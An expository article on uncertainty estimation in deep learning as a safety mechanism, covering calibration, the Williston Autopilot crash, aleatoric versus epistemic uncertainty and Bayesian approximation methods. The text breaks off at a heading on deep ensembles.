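# Uncertainty estimation as a safety mechanism in deep learning

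## What an uncertainty estimate is and how it could make a system safer

Uncertainty estimation in deep learning means attaching to each output of a neural network a measure, called an uncertainty estimate, of how wrong that output may be. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights, which a training procedure tunes until the outputs fit a collection of known examples. An uncertainty estimate can be a single number (a 7% chance that a diagnosis is mistaken), an interval (a distance between 38 and 44 meters) or a set (the animal is a wolf or a husky). Much of the interest in such estimates comes from safety. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, an introduction for policy readers, describe the hope that a system that recognizes when it is likely to fail could be useful where it performs well and harmless where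 it does not.

### Scores, softmax and confidence

A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. Given a photograph, it runs the pixel values through a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps, and ends with one number for each class. These numbers are the logits. A logit can take any value, positive or negative, and a higher one favors its class over the others. To turn the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into probabilities, classifiers typically apply the softmax function:

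$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values sum to one. The result is the predictive distribution, the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible answers for one input. The model's answer is the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Suppose a camera system produces logits of 3, 1 and 0 for "car", "truck" and "empty road". Their exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 23.8, so the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The answer is "car", with a confidence of 0.84. The simplest uncertainty estimate is one minus the confidence, here 0.16.

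Many networks predict a quantity instead of a class, for example the distance to whatever each pixel of an image shows. This is regression, and an ordinary regression network outputs one number with no indication of doubt. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, describe a common remedy, which is to give the network a second output. It then predicts a mean $\hat{y}$ and a variance $\hat{\sigma}^2$, which together define a bell-shaped predictive distribution around the mean. For a true value $y$, training minimizes

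$$\frac{(y-\hat{y})^2}{2\hat{\sigma}^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log\hat{\sigma}^2$$

A large variance reduces the penalty for error in the first term but raises the second term. If a prediction is off by 2 meters, a variance of 1 gives a loss of 2.0, a variance of 4 gives 1.19, and a variance of 100 gives 2.32. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, 4. Nobody knows the error on a new input in advance, so training pushes the variance toward the average squared error on similar inputs. This requires no labels for the uncertainty. Kendall and Gal expect a small variance for a richly textured scene and a large one for a featureless wall. They warn that a variance learned this way cannot by itself identify inputs from outside the training data, because it reflects noise in the data (aleatoric uncertainty) and not the model's lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty).

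### Why confidence is not the chance of being right

Softmax outputs are positive and sum to 1 whatever the logits are, but only testing can show whether the model is right in 84% of the cases where its confidence is 0.84. Researchers call this match between confidence and accuracy calibration. Doubling the three logits in the example, to 6, 2 and 0, keeps the answer "car" but raises the confidence to 0.98. Halving them lowers it to 0.63. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that dividing all the logits by a constant never changes the top answer. A classifier's accuracy therefore doesn't constrain the overall scale of its logits, and only the training loss does.

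Classifiers are usually trained to minimize the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. In theory this is a good choice, because the loss, averaged over the true distribution of the data, is lowest exactly when the predicted probabilities match the real ones. Rudner and Toner attribute poor confidence scores to training that optimizes for accurate outputs and not for calibrated probabilities. This is a little too simple, since the loss does discourage confident mistakes to some extent, as they acknowledge in a note. However, training sets are finite, and large networks can fit them almost perfectly. Once a network classifies nearly every training example correctly, it can still lower its loss by raising its confidence. The loss on a correct answer is 0.105 at a probability of 0.9, 0.010 at 0.99 and 0.001 at 0.999. Confidence therefore keeps rising on the training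 examples and also on new inputs, where the network is right less often.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) showed the effect by comparing LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. In one training run of a similar network, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on those images rose, because the network's probabilities got worse even as it chose the right answer more often.

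A model's confidence can also be too low. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found this tendency in recent image classifiers on images like those they were trained on, so a user cannot simply lower a model's reported confidence by a fixed amount.

A second problem is that softmax cannot express "none of the above". Rudner and Toner give the example of a zip-code reader that is shown a bug splattered across the page and must still divide its probability among the ten digits. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a two-class network with logits of 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog" gives "cat" a probability of 0.88, and so does one with logits of −7 and −9. If low logits for both classes were a sign that the picture resembled neither animal, the softmax output would lose that information. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues,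 2021) describes a network trained on cats and dogs that receives a picture of a bird. Under softmax, such a network can still assign "dog" a probability of 0.99.

In *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) show a standard ResNet50 labeling a pelican as a jeweler's loupe with 86.9% confidence and a pug as a swing with 94.95%. Both photographs come from ImageNet-A, whose compilers selected images that expose overconfidence, so the examples show that such confident errors are possible but not how common they are.

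### The Williston crash

Kendall and Gal motivate their work with the first death in a car controlled by a driver-assistance system, in May 2016. In their account, the perception system confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky. They argue that if the system had assigned high uncertainty to that mistake, it may have been able to make a better decision "and likely avoid disaster".

The detail about the bright sky comes from a Tesla statement, quoted by The Next Web (2016), that neither Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance suite, nor the driver noticed the white side of the trailer against a brightly lit sky. Tesla said the trailer went unnoticed, which is not quite the same as saying it was mistaken for sky.

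*Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, describes a crash near Williston, Florida. A Tesla Model S traveling at 74 miles per hour struck the side of a semitrailer that was turning left across the highway. The board identified the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. Autopilot's design contributed by allowing long periods of driver disengagement. During 37 minutes of use on that trip, the car registered the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds. The board concluded that the system was not designed to identify a truck crossing the car's path and did not identify this one. The car's data contain no record of it detecting any object. The images that investigators recovered from its camera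 belong to an unrelated event, so nobody can check how the software interpreted the trailer.

NHTSA (2017), the US road-safety regulator, explained that the emergency brake worked only when the camera and the radar agreed. The camera's software classified vehicles using a large set of images of their rear ends, so it was not built to recognize the side of a trailer. The radar was designed to pick up vehicles moving along the same line as the car. The designers had also tuned the system to avoid braking for no reason. NHTSA found no defect, and none of the dozen manufacturers it surveyed reported an emergency brake designed for crossing traffic in that generation of cars.

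For an uncertainty estimate to make the car brake, the software would have had to produce a high value for a stretch of road where it had detected nothing, because of an object unlike its reference images. The braking logic would then have had to act on one doubtful sensor, against the rule that both must agree. With cruise control on, the car could already brake for an object that the camera detected but could not classify, as long as the radar detected it too, but this provision was never triggered. An uncertainty estimate could more plausibly have helped by warning the driver. NHTSA calculated that the trailer was visible for at least seven seconds, and NTSB investigators put the available time at up to 10.4 seconds, so an early alarm might have left time to brake if the driver had reacted to it. On this evidence, an uncertainty estimate could possibly have prevented the death, but Kendall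 and Gal's "likely" is hard to defend.

### The safety argument in four premises

Engineers have long built devices that fail in a harmless way, such as electrical fuses and the dead man's switch on a train. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, treats a model's option to withhold a prediction as the equivalent for machine learning: the model declines to answer (abstention), and typically a person examines the case. Gawlikowski and colleagues reason in the same way when they write that uncertain predictions "can be ignored or passed to human experts". *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a work on models that may decline to answer, holds that a system which cannot signal its likely errors cannot count as truly safe. That makes such a signal necessary for safety. To show that the signal also delivers safety takes a longer argument:

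1. The estimate is higher where the model is more often wrong.
2. The value of the estimate has a known meaning.
3. Both of these hold on inputs unlike the training data.
4. A safer action exists, and the system or its operator takes it.

Therefore the system catches its harmful errors before they do damage.

Premise 1 requires a model's uncertainty to differ between its errors and its correct answers. If it were the same for both, no threshold would separate them, and reviewing the most uncertain cases would find no more errors than reviewing cases at random.

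A correct ordering doesn't determine where to put the threshold, and premise 2 rules out a threshold in the wrong place. Suppose an unnoticed error is 100 times as bad as having to do a manual check. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 1%. If a model reports a 0.5% chance of error when the real figure is 5%, an operator who trusts the number will accept cases that should have been checked. Rudner and Toner make a similar point about eye scans: a doctor would treat a patient with a 0.1% chance of disease differently from one with a 30% chance, even though a classifier would label both as unlikely to have the disease.

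A model can satisfy either of these premises without the other. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) tested seven 3D reconstruction models on 13 datasets. Within an image, each model's confidence was generally higher where its errors were smaller. But the models were overconfident wherever the audit had ground truth for comparison, and most of all where they were most confident. Training the confidence output to the optimum of its loss calibrated it on the training frames but left it overconfident on held-out ones, much like the classifiers that Guo and colleagues studied. Conversely, a classifier that is right 90% of the time and reports 0.9 for every input is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding its errors.

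Premise 3 rules out confident mistakes in unfamiliar situations, such as when a car trained on San Francisco's roads meets snow in Boston. This is a demanding requirement. The correction methods that Guo and colleagues review all assume that the data in use come from the same distribution as the training data, and Rudner and Toner stress that no guarantee carries over to inputs that differ meaningfully. One reason, Varshney explains, is that classifiers report the most doubt near the decision boundary, the line where one answer gives way to another. Where training examples are plentiful, this is sensible, because the boundary runs through the region where the classes really overlap. Where there are none, the model's built-in assumptions determine the boundary's position, and distance from it means very little. Varshney advises always having a person review rare combinations of features, whatever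 the model's confidence. This is prudent, but it does not use the estimate in exactly the cases premise 3 is about, and it requires some other way of recognizing that a combination is rare.

Premise 4 requires an alarm to change what happens next. Guo and colleagues imagine a car that relies more on its other sensors when the detection network is unsure, and a diagnostic system that hands control to a doctor. According to *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016), human intervention suits applications with sufficiently long time scales. A loan officer may have days to review a file, whereas the car at Williston was traveling at about 33 meters per second. Human oversight also does not always work. The NTSB report cites research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation, and the driver in the Williston crash had already received seven visual warnings to hold the wheel.

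Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion should be weaker, because the premises are about rates. Among 10,000 answers with a well-calibrated confidence of 99%, about 100 are wrong, and a system that acts on every answer will act on those 100. An operator can lower that number by requiring higher confidence, but then more answers have to be checked.

The argument also doesn't cover harm done with accurate predictions, because its premises concern only error, a mismatch between what a model predicts and what is the case. A swindler with an accurate model of who is likely to fall for a scam doesn't need better uncertainty estimates, since the model's low uncertainty would be correct and would make the fraud more efficient. The same holds for a system that pursues a harmful objective and predicts the results of its actions well. In less dramatic cases, the harm depends on whose interests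 the measure of error reflects. Varshney observes that in lending, the usual measure fits the lender's perspective and leaves out those of the applicant and of a society that wants fair treatment for protected groups, so a model could forecast repayment very well and still discriminate. Researchers therefore treat these as separate problems. The agenda that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarizes puts detecting malicious use under monitoring and representing human values under alignment, and lists both apart from reliability in unusual situations.

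## Noise in the data and ignorance in the model

A model can be unsure for two different reasons. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare asking whether a coin will land on heads or tails with asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili would give each answer a probability of one half in both cases. A dictionary would show that "kichwa" means head, but no reference work can settle the coin toss.

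The uncertainty about the toss is aleatoric, which means it comes from noise or ambiguity in the data and more data of the same kind would not remove it. The uncertainty about the word is epistemic, which means more data or a better model could reduce it, because it comes from a lack of knowledge.

### From engineering to deep learning

Noise and ignorance are old ideas in the study of probability, and engineers made them a practical tool for risk analysis. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) describes the usual treatment. Analysts represent noise, which engineers tend to call aleatory variation, with probability distributions that they carry through their calculations. They reduce ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, with better measurements or finer models. A dam designer, for instance, can use a distribution to describe how a river's yearly peak flow varies, but may have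 epistemic uncertainty about that distribution because the records cover only thirty years.

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024) write in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that a few machine-learning researchers were using the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" by 2012, and that the terms became popular after Yarin Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis and Kendall and Gal's 2017 paper. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) report in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* that by 2024 a new preprint mentioning both terms appeared almost every day.

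A system that has to answer immediately may have no use for the distinction between noise and ignorance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that it becomes useful once the system can refuse, wait or collect more information, and the safety argument depends on those options. They borrow the example of a weather forecaster, who can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or can estimate it at 20% from little data and be unsure of that estimate. With the reliable 50%, a farmer can weigh the cost of a spoiled harvest against the cost of waiting. The uncertain 20% is a reason to get more data first, or to act cautiously until they arrive.

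The distinction also matters for premise 3, which concerns inputs unlike the training data. Kendall and Gal expected epistemic uncertainty, but not aleatoric uncertainty, to rise on such inputs. If they were right, an alarm for unfamiliar situations should use only the epistemic estimate, so that blurred but ordinary pictures do not set it off.

### Splitting the total

A single predictive distribution is not enough to separate noise in the data from ignorance in the model. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) assigns zero epistemic uncertainty (ignorance in the model) to a learner that reports only one distribution, because such a learner treats its probabilities as exactly known. Researchers therefore compare several plausible models, such as networks trained from different random starts, and treat disagreement among them as a sign of ignorance.

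For classification the common yardstick is Shannon entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$. It is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and 1 bit for an even choice between two classes. Take $M$ models with predictive distributions $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(M)}$ and call their average $\bar{p}$. Then

$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\big(p^{(m)}\big)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

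The aleatoric term is the doubt that would remain, on average, if one knew which model was right. The remainder, $I$, is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model. It measures how much knowing the right model would reduce the doubt about the answer, and it is zero when all the models agree. Here are some values for two models and two classes:

| Model A | Model B | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
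|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 99/1 | 1/99 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 99/1 | 50/50 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| 99/1 | 99/1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Two models that both predict 50/50 have the same average prediction as two models that contradict each other, one giving 99% and the other 1%, so an operator who sees only the average cannot tell the two cases apart. Suppose a wrong answer causes a loss of 100 units. Acting on the average gives an expected loss of 50 in either case. If further study could establish which of the contradictory models is right, the expected loss would fall to 1. If both models correctly predict 50/50, finding out which is better gains nothing, and the operator can only choose the action that does the least harm if it turns out to be wrong.

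For regression, the usual decomposition uses variance. Each model $m$ predicts a mean $\hat{y}_m$ and a variance $\hat{\sigma}^2_m$, and

$$\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(y)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\text{average of } \hat{\sigma}^2_m}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\text{variance of } \hat{y}_m}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

If one model puts an obstacle at 38 meters and another puts it at 44, each with a variance of 4, the aleatoric part is 4, the epistemic part is 9 and the total is 13.

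### A coin under a cup

Suppose someone has already tossed the coin and covered it with a cup. The result is fixed, and anyone can learn it by lifting the cup, so the uncertainty looks epistemic. But a classifier that sees only photographs of covered coins will never beat 50% accuracy, however many labeled photographs it trains on. If the test is whether more training data reduces the uncertainty, then the uncertainty is aleatoric.

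Hüllermeier and Waegeman discuss a more practical version, in which two classes overlap when described by one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added. If benign and malignant moles overlap in size but a laboratory test can tell them apart, the uncertainty is noise for a model that receives only the size, but ignorance for a clinic that can order the test. Even a die roll is deterministic given enough microscopic information, according to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), which contrasts such cases with randomness built into a physical theory, as in quantum mechanics. The engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, cited by Kirchhof and colleagues, concluded that modelers choose which label to apply, and that the choice shows which uncertainties they mean to reduce. The same difficulty arises with a chatbot that can ask its user for more information.

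*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty, mutual information, can conflict with the common definition of it as the part that more training data removes. In the paper's example, inputs come from two regions. All the training data come from region 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. In region 1, every label equals a fixed hidden bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A model that must predict a label in region 1 has one bit of uncertainty, all of it mutual information, so the standard measure classifies it as entirely epistemic. More data from region 0 would never reduce this uncertainty, so under the common definition it isn't epistemic. A single label from region 1 would eliminate it.

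Young therefore separates ignorance that more of the same data can remove from ignorance that requires data from somewhere else. This matters for safety because a car trained in San Francisco will not learn about Boston's snow from another million miles in San Francisco. A team that responds to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more of its usual data could spend a lot of money without learning anything relevant.

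Bickford Smith and colleagues argue, more radically, that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are too few for all the quantities the field uses them to describe. They find "aleatoric" used for the randomness in the training labels, the randomness in the test labels and the average entropy of the models' predictions, which need not be equal. They propose defining uncertainty in terms of a decision, as the expected loss of the best available action. Its reducible part is the amount by which a specified kind of new data is expected to lower that loss.

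In reply, a 2026 paper by Sale, Kotelevskii, Panov and Hüllermeier calls the dichotomy "meaningful and indispensable" in its title. According to *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026), their defense is that the split was always relative to a stated setup. Once a designer specifies what may change (the amount of data, the input features, the class of models), each piece of uncertainty clearly counts as one kind or the other, and the alleged failures are faults in particular formulas rather than in the split itself. Alamri and colleagues accept this defense, provided that researchers state the setup.

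The defense handles the covered coin, since uncertainty about the coin is noise if the cup stays down and ignorance if somebody may lift it. But an epistemic estimate is then of limited use by itself, because without a statement of what may change, an operator can't know whether a high value calls for more examples, another sensor or a larger network.

### Disagreement is not quite ignorance

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) raise a separate objection, about the formula, in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. They consider a learner estimating the probability of the positive class in a two-class problem. If it knows nothing, every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The entropy decomposition then gives 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and only 0.28 of epistemic, because most of those values would, if true, mean a noisy outcome. A second learner has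 ruled out everything except exactly 0 and exactly 1. It knows more than the first, because it knows that the outcome involves no chance, but its epistemic uncertainty is the maximum of one bit. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses better than it measures ignorance.

They also object that the value changes when a belief shifts without widening. They report 0.04 bits for a belief spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7, and 0.08 bits for one spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.85. The effect is real but smaller than they report. Alamri and colleagues' figures for the same two beliefs convert to 0.039 and 0.043 bits.

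The most basic objection to treating total uncertainty as the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty concerns a model that hasn't learned anything yet. Its total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If the two share a scale, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty leaves zero for aleatoric uncertainty, even when the data are very noisy. The aleatoric figure is only the model's current estimate of the noise, which is unreliable when the model has learned little.

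Alamri and colleagues answer that such axioms are choices about how to score predictions. Under the logarithmic loss that classifiers usually minimize, a learner torn between 0 and 1 loses the most by not knowing which is right, so its mutual information should be high. This is a fair defense of using mutual information to decide what data to collect, since one observation would be enough for that learner to find out. It is less convincing for a safety alarm, because a threshold of 0.5 bits would trigger the alarm for the learner that has narrowed the matter down to two possibilities but not for the one that knows nothing.

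Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024) propose one of several alternatives in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*. They treat each class separately and measure its epistemic uncertainty as the variance of its predicted probability across models. For the contradictory models in the table, this gives an epistemic part of 0.24 out of a total of 0.25. The measure doesn't change when a belief shifts without changing shape. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) adopt it in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* and write that it avoids the violations found by Wimmer and colleagues. That claim is too strong, because the variance is still lower for the learner that knows nothing (0.08) than for the one that has narrowed the probability down to 0 or 1 (0.25).

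Pairwise measures compare each model with every other model instead of with the average. One of them averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is large when models contradict each other, about 3.2 bits for the contradictory models in the table, but Alamri and colleagues show that it can become infinite if one model gives a class zero probability and another does not.

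A credal set changes the representation more deeply because it is a set of probability distributions with no weights attached. The whole range from 0 to 1 represents complete ignorance, while the single point 0.5 represents a coin known to be fair. If the two contradictory models mark the ends of a range, the probability lies between 0.01 and 0.99, and the noise between 0.08 and 1 bit. This range describes ignorance more accurately than an average of 0.72 bits. However, Wimmer and colleagues caution that credal sets do not necessarily make the total uncertainty easier to split, and they require more computation.

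### The two estimates move together

Even a flawed formula might be useful if its two parts responded to different things. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They applied the entropy decomposition to twelve methods that produce a spread of predictions and checked whether the aleatoric and epistemic estimates ranked the images differently. The rank correlations ran from 0.78 to 0.99, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods.

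Some correlation is expected because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet than clear ones, so the models have fewer of them to learn from. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this unavoidable correlation by comparing the models' epistemic estimates with the disagreement among human annotators, and found that it was at most 0.45.

They also found a pair of scores with a correlation of only 0.15, so the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated to some degree. One score was an ordinary classifier's uncertainty. The other came from the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an input lies from the training examples in the network's internal representation. This method was the best at recognizing corrupted images and carried no information about annotator disagreement. But as designed, it uses examples of unfamiliar images. In this benchmark those examples had the same type and strength of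 corruption as the test images, and the method's lead disappeared with slightly stronger corruption.

Wimmer and colleagues found a related problem when they varied the size of the training set. The noise in a dataset does not depend on how much of it a model has seen, so the aleatoric estimate should not start high and then fall, but it did so in three of four experiments as the training set grew. They also trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed them random polygons. Both the aleatoric and epistemic estimates from an ensemble of ten networks rose, although only the networks' ignorance had increased.

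This raises a problem for Kendall and Gal's expectation about unfamiliar inputs. *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026) lists three studies, including the one by Mucsányi and colleagues, in which the aleatoric part of the entropy decomposition detected out-of-distribution inputs better than the epistemic part. A likely reason is that models often give flatter probabilities for strange images, which raises the average entropy whether or not the models disagree. An alarm that discards the aleatoric part could therefore lose some of its best evidence. The loss matters less for catching ordinary errors, since premise 1 requires only the total, which Wimmer and colleagues found behaved fairly sensibly.

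### Mistakes that all the models share

Disagreement cannot reveal an error on which all the models agree. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, demonstrate this with a small regression problem in which they know the truth. Inputs $x$ lie between 0 and 1, and the outputs are

$$y = \sin\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right) + \varepsilon$$

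where the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance $x^4$. To the left of $x = 0.4$ the curve swings up and down more than seven times and there is almost no noise (a standard deviation of 0.01 at $x = 0.1$). Fewer than a fifth of the examples fall there. To the right, the curve is smooth and the noise is heavy, with a standard deviation of 0.81 at $x = 0.9$. A good method should therefore report ignorance on the left and noise on the right.

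The experimenters trained a deep ensemble of ten small networks, each predicting a mean and a variance. On the left, the networks missed the true curve in much the same way, a systematic error that statisticians call bias. The ensemble's epistemic estimate stayed low because its members agreed. Its aleatoric estimate was far above the real noise because training pushes a learned variance toward the average squared error, whatever the cause of the error. If the noise variance is 0.0001 and the networks miss the curve by 0.5, the best variance is about 0.25, and the decomposition counts nearly all of it as noise.

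Next they asked how much of the variation between possible models the ensemble captures. A trained network depends on random choices during training, such as its initial weights, and on which examples are in the training set. The members of a deep ensemble share one training set, so their disagreement reflects only the random choices. For comparison, the experimenters drew 20 fresh datasets and trained ten networks on each. The predictions of these 200 networks varied more than the ensemble's. Every other method they tried also captured less variation than the 200 networks showed, including ensembles whose members train on resampled versions of the data.

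Jiménez and colleagues found the same pattern on a real regression dataset as on the one-dimensional curve, which was designed to be difficult and is limited evidence about large networks. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, built 13 partly synthetic datasets with known true uncertainty, and most of the methods they tested also missed the bias. Alamri and colleagues produced the effect by making a network too small. With 20,000 training examples, networks with one or two hidden units were more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted. The excess looked like noise because more data would not have reduced it, but wider networks removed it.

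Young's hidden bit is an extreme case. Predictors trained well across many such problems all learn to answer 50/50 in region 1, so their disagreement shrinks to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty remains one bit.

Whether bias should count as epistemic depends partly on the definition. Kirchhof and colleagues note that some researchers count as aleatoric any error that the best model in a given class would still make. Under that definition, the decomposition is less wrong about a network that is too small, but the operator is no safer, because calling the error "noise" suggests that nothing can be done when a larger model would fix it. For high-stakes uses, Jiménez and colleagues advise checking for bias separately on held-out data or with expert knowledge, combining several methods, and treating an epistemic estimate as a lower bound. A low estimate then does not show that the model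 has learned enough to be trusted, though a high one is still a reason for caution.

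## Estimates from many models: Bayesian networks, dropout and ensembles

An uncertainty estimate based on disagreement between models depends on which models are compared. Bayesian statistics includes every possible setting of the network's weights and counts each one in proportion to how plausible it is given the training data.

### The integral over weights

The designer starts with a prior $p(w)$, a probability distribution over the weights $w$ that expresses what is plausible before seeing any data. A common choice is a bell curve centered on zero for each weight. Bayes' rule combines it with the likelihood $p(D \mid w)$, the probability that a network with those weights gives to the labels in the training data $D$:

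$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{\int p(D \mid w')\,p(w')\,dw'}$$

The result is the posterior. For a new input $x$, the predictive distribution is the average of the predictions of all possible networks, each counted by its posterior probability:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw$$

Suppose there were only three possible settings, with posterior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and they gave "car" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, respectively. The weighted average would be 0.67.

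Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network. Trying just ten values for each of a million weights would mean $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$ combinations, and the posterior's shape, with its many separate peaks, is too complicated for an exact formula. The denominator in Bayes' rule is an integral over the same weights, so we can't compute how probable a particular setting of the weights is either. We can easily compute how much more plausible one setting is than another, because the denominator cancels.

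Practical methods replace the integral with a plain average over a modest number of settings, $w_1, \dots, w_T$. They differ mainly in how they find those settings. Prediction takes $T$ passes through a network instead of one.

### Variational inference and Markov chains

Variational inference picks a simple distribution $q$ and tunes it to resemble the posterior. The version called Bayes by Backprop, from *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015), gives each weight its own independent bell curve:

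$$q_\theta(w) = \prod_i \mathcal{N}(w_i;\, \mu_i, \sigma_i^2)$$

The aim is to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $q$ to the posterior. That quantity contains the unknown denominator, but the denominator is the same for every $q$, so training can maximize this expression instead, which is known as the evidence lower bound:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q_\theta(w)}\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\theta(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

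The first term rewards a good fit to the data, and the second penalizes $q$ for moving away from the prior. At each step, the procedure draws a random value for every weight from that weight's bell curve, runs the network and adjusts the means and spreads by the usual gradient method. Storing a mean and a spread for every weight doubles the number of parameters. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), a survey of such methods, also reports a significant overhead in training and prediction.

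Independent bell curves cannot express that certain values of two weights are plausible only in combination. They also have a single peak, and the divergence penalizes $q$ only slightly for missing the posterior's other peaks. If the posterior consists of two equal peaks far apart, a $q$ that fits one perfectly and misses the other has a divergence of just 1 bit. A bell curve wide enough to cover both would have a far larger divergence, because it would put much of its probability between them, where the posterior is close to zero.

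Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) moves through the space of weights without assuming a shape for the posterior, and in the long run it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. At each step it proposes new weights, then accepts or rejects them using the ratio of their posterior density to that of the current weights. The denominator in Bayes' rule cancels out of this ratio, so it does not need to be computed. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) makes the moves longer and better directed by treating the weights as the position of a particle, giving it a random push and using gradients to follow its path.

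HMC would sample from the true posterior given unlimited time, but no test can rule out that a finite chain has missed an important region. It also requires an extreme amount of computation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used 512 specialized processors to apply HMC to a 20-layer network that classifies the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Each sample took 70,248 gradient computations over the whole training set, and the full run required as much computation as 60 million epochs (passes through the data) of ordinary training. They intended it as a reference for judging other methods, not as a practical tool.

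Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is a less computationally demanding form of MCMC. It adds a set amount of random noise to ordinary training updates, which use small batches of examples, and saves some of the weights along the way. It skips the accept-or-reject step, so its samples are biased. In Izmailov and colleagues' comparison, it ran for 10,000 epochs and kept 900 samples, each of which must be stored and needs its own forward pass for every prediction.

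### Dropout and SWAG

Designers already train many networks with dropout, which sets a random selection of internal units to zero at every training step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. They normally switch it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. Running the same input through the network 30 times, with different units missing each time, gives 30 predictions. Their average is the answer and their spread is the uncertainty estimate. Gal and Ghahramani interpreted this procedure, known as Monte Carlo dropout, as approximate Bayesian inference.

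The method requires no extra training for a network that already uses dropout, and prediction takes one pass per sample. However, all the samples come from one trained network with different units removed, so they tend to make similar predictions. The size of the estimate also depends on the dropout rate, which designers often choose to prevent overfitting. Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that the method tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, especially far from the training data.

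*A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019) introduces SWAG, short for stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian. Toward the end of training, the weights keep moving around a good solution. SWAG records these positions and fits a Gaussian centered on their average. The Gaussian's spread combines a separate variance for each weight with a few directions in which the weights moved together, so SWAG captures some of the correlations between weights that Bayes by Backprop ignores. Each prediction averages over several networks drawn from the Gaussian. SWAG needs only one training run, plus memory for the recorded directions, but it samples only networks near where that run ended.

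### Deep ensembles and separate solutions

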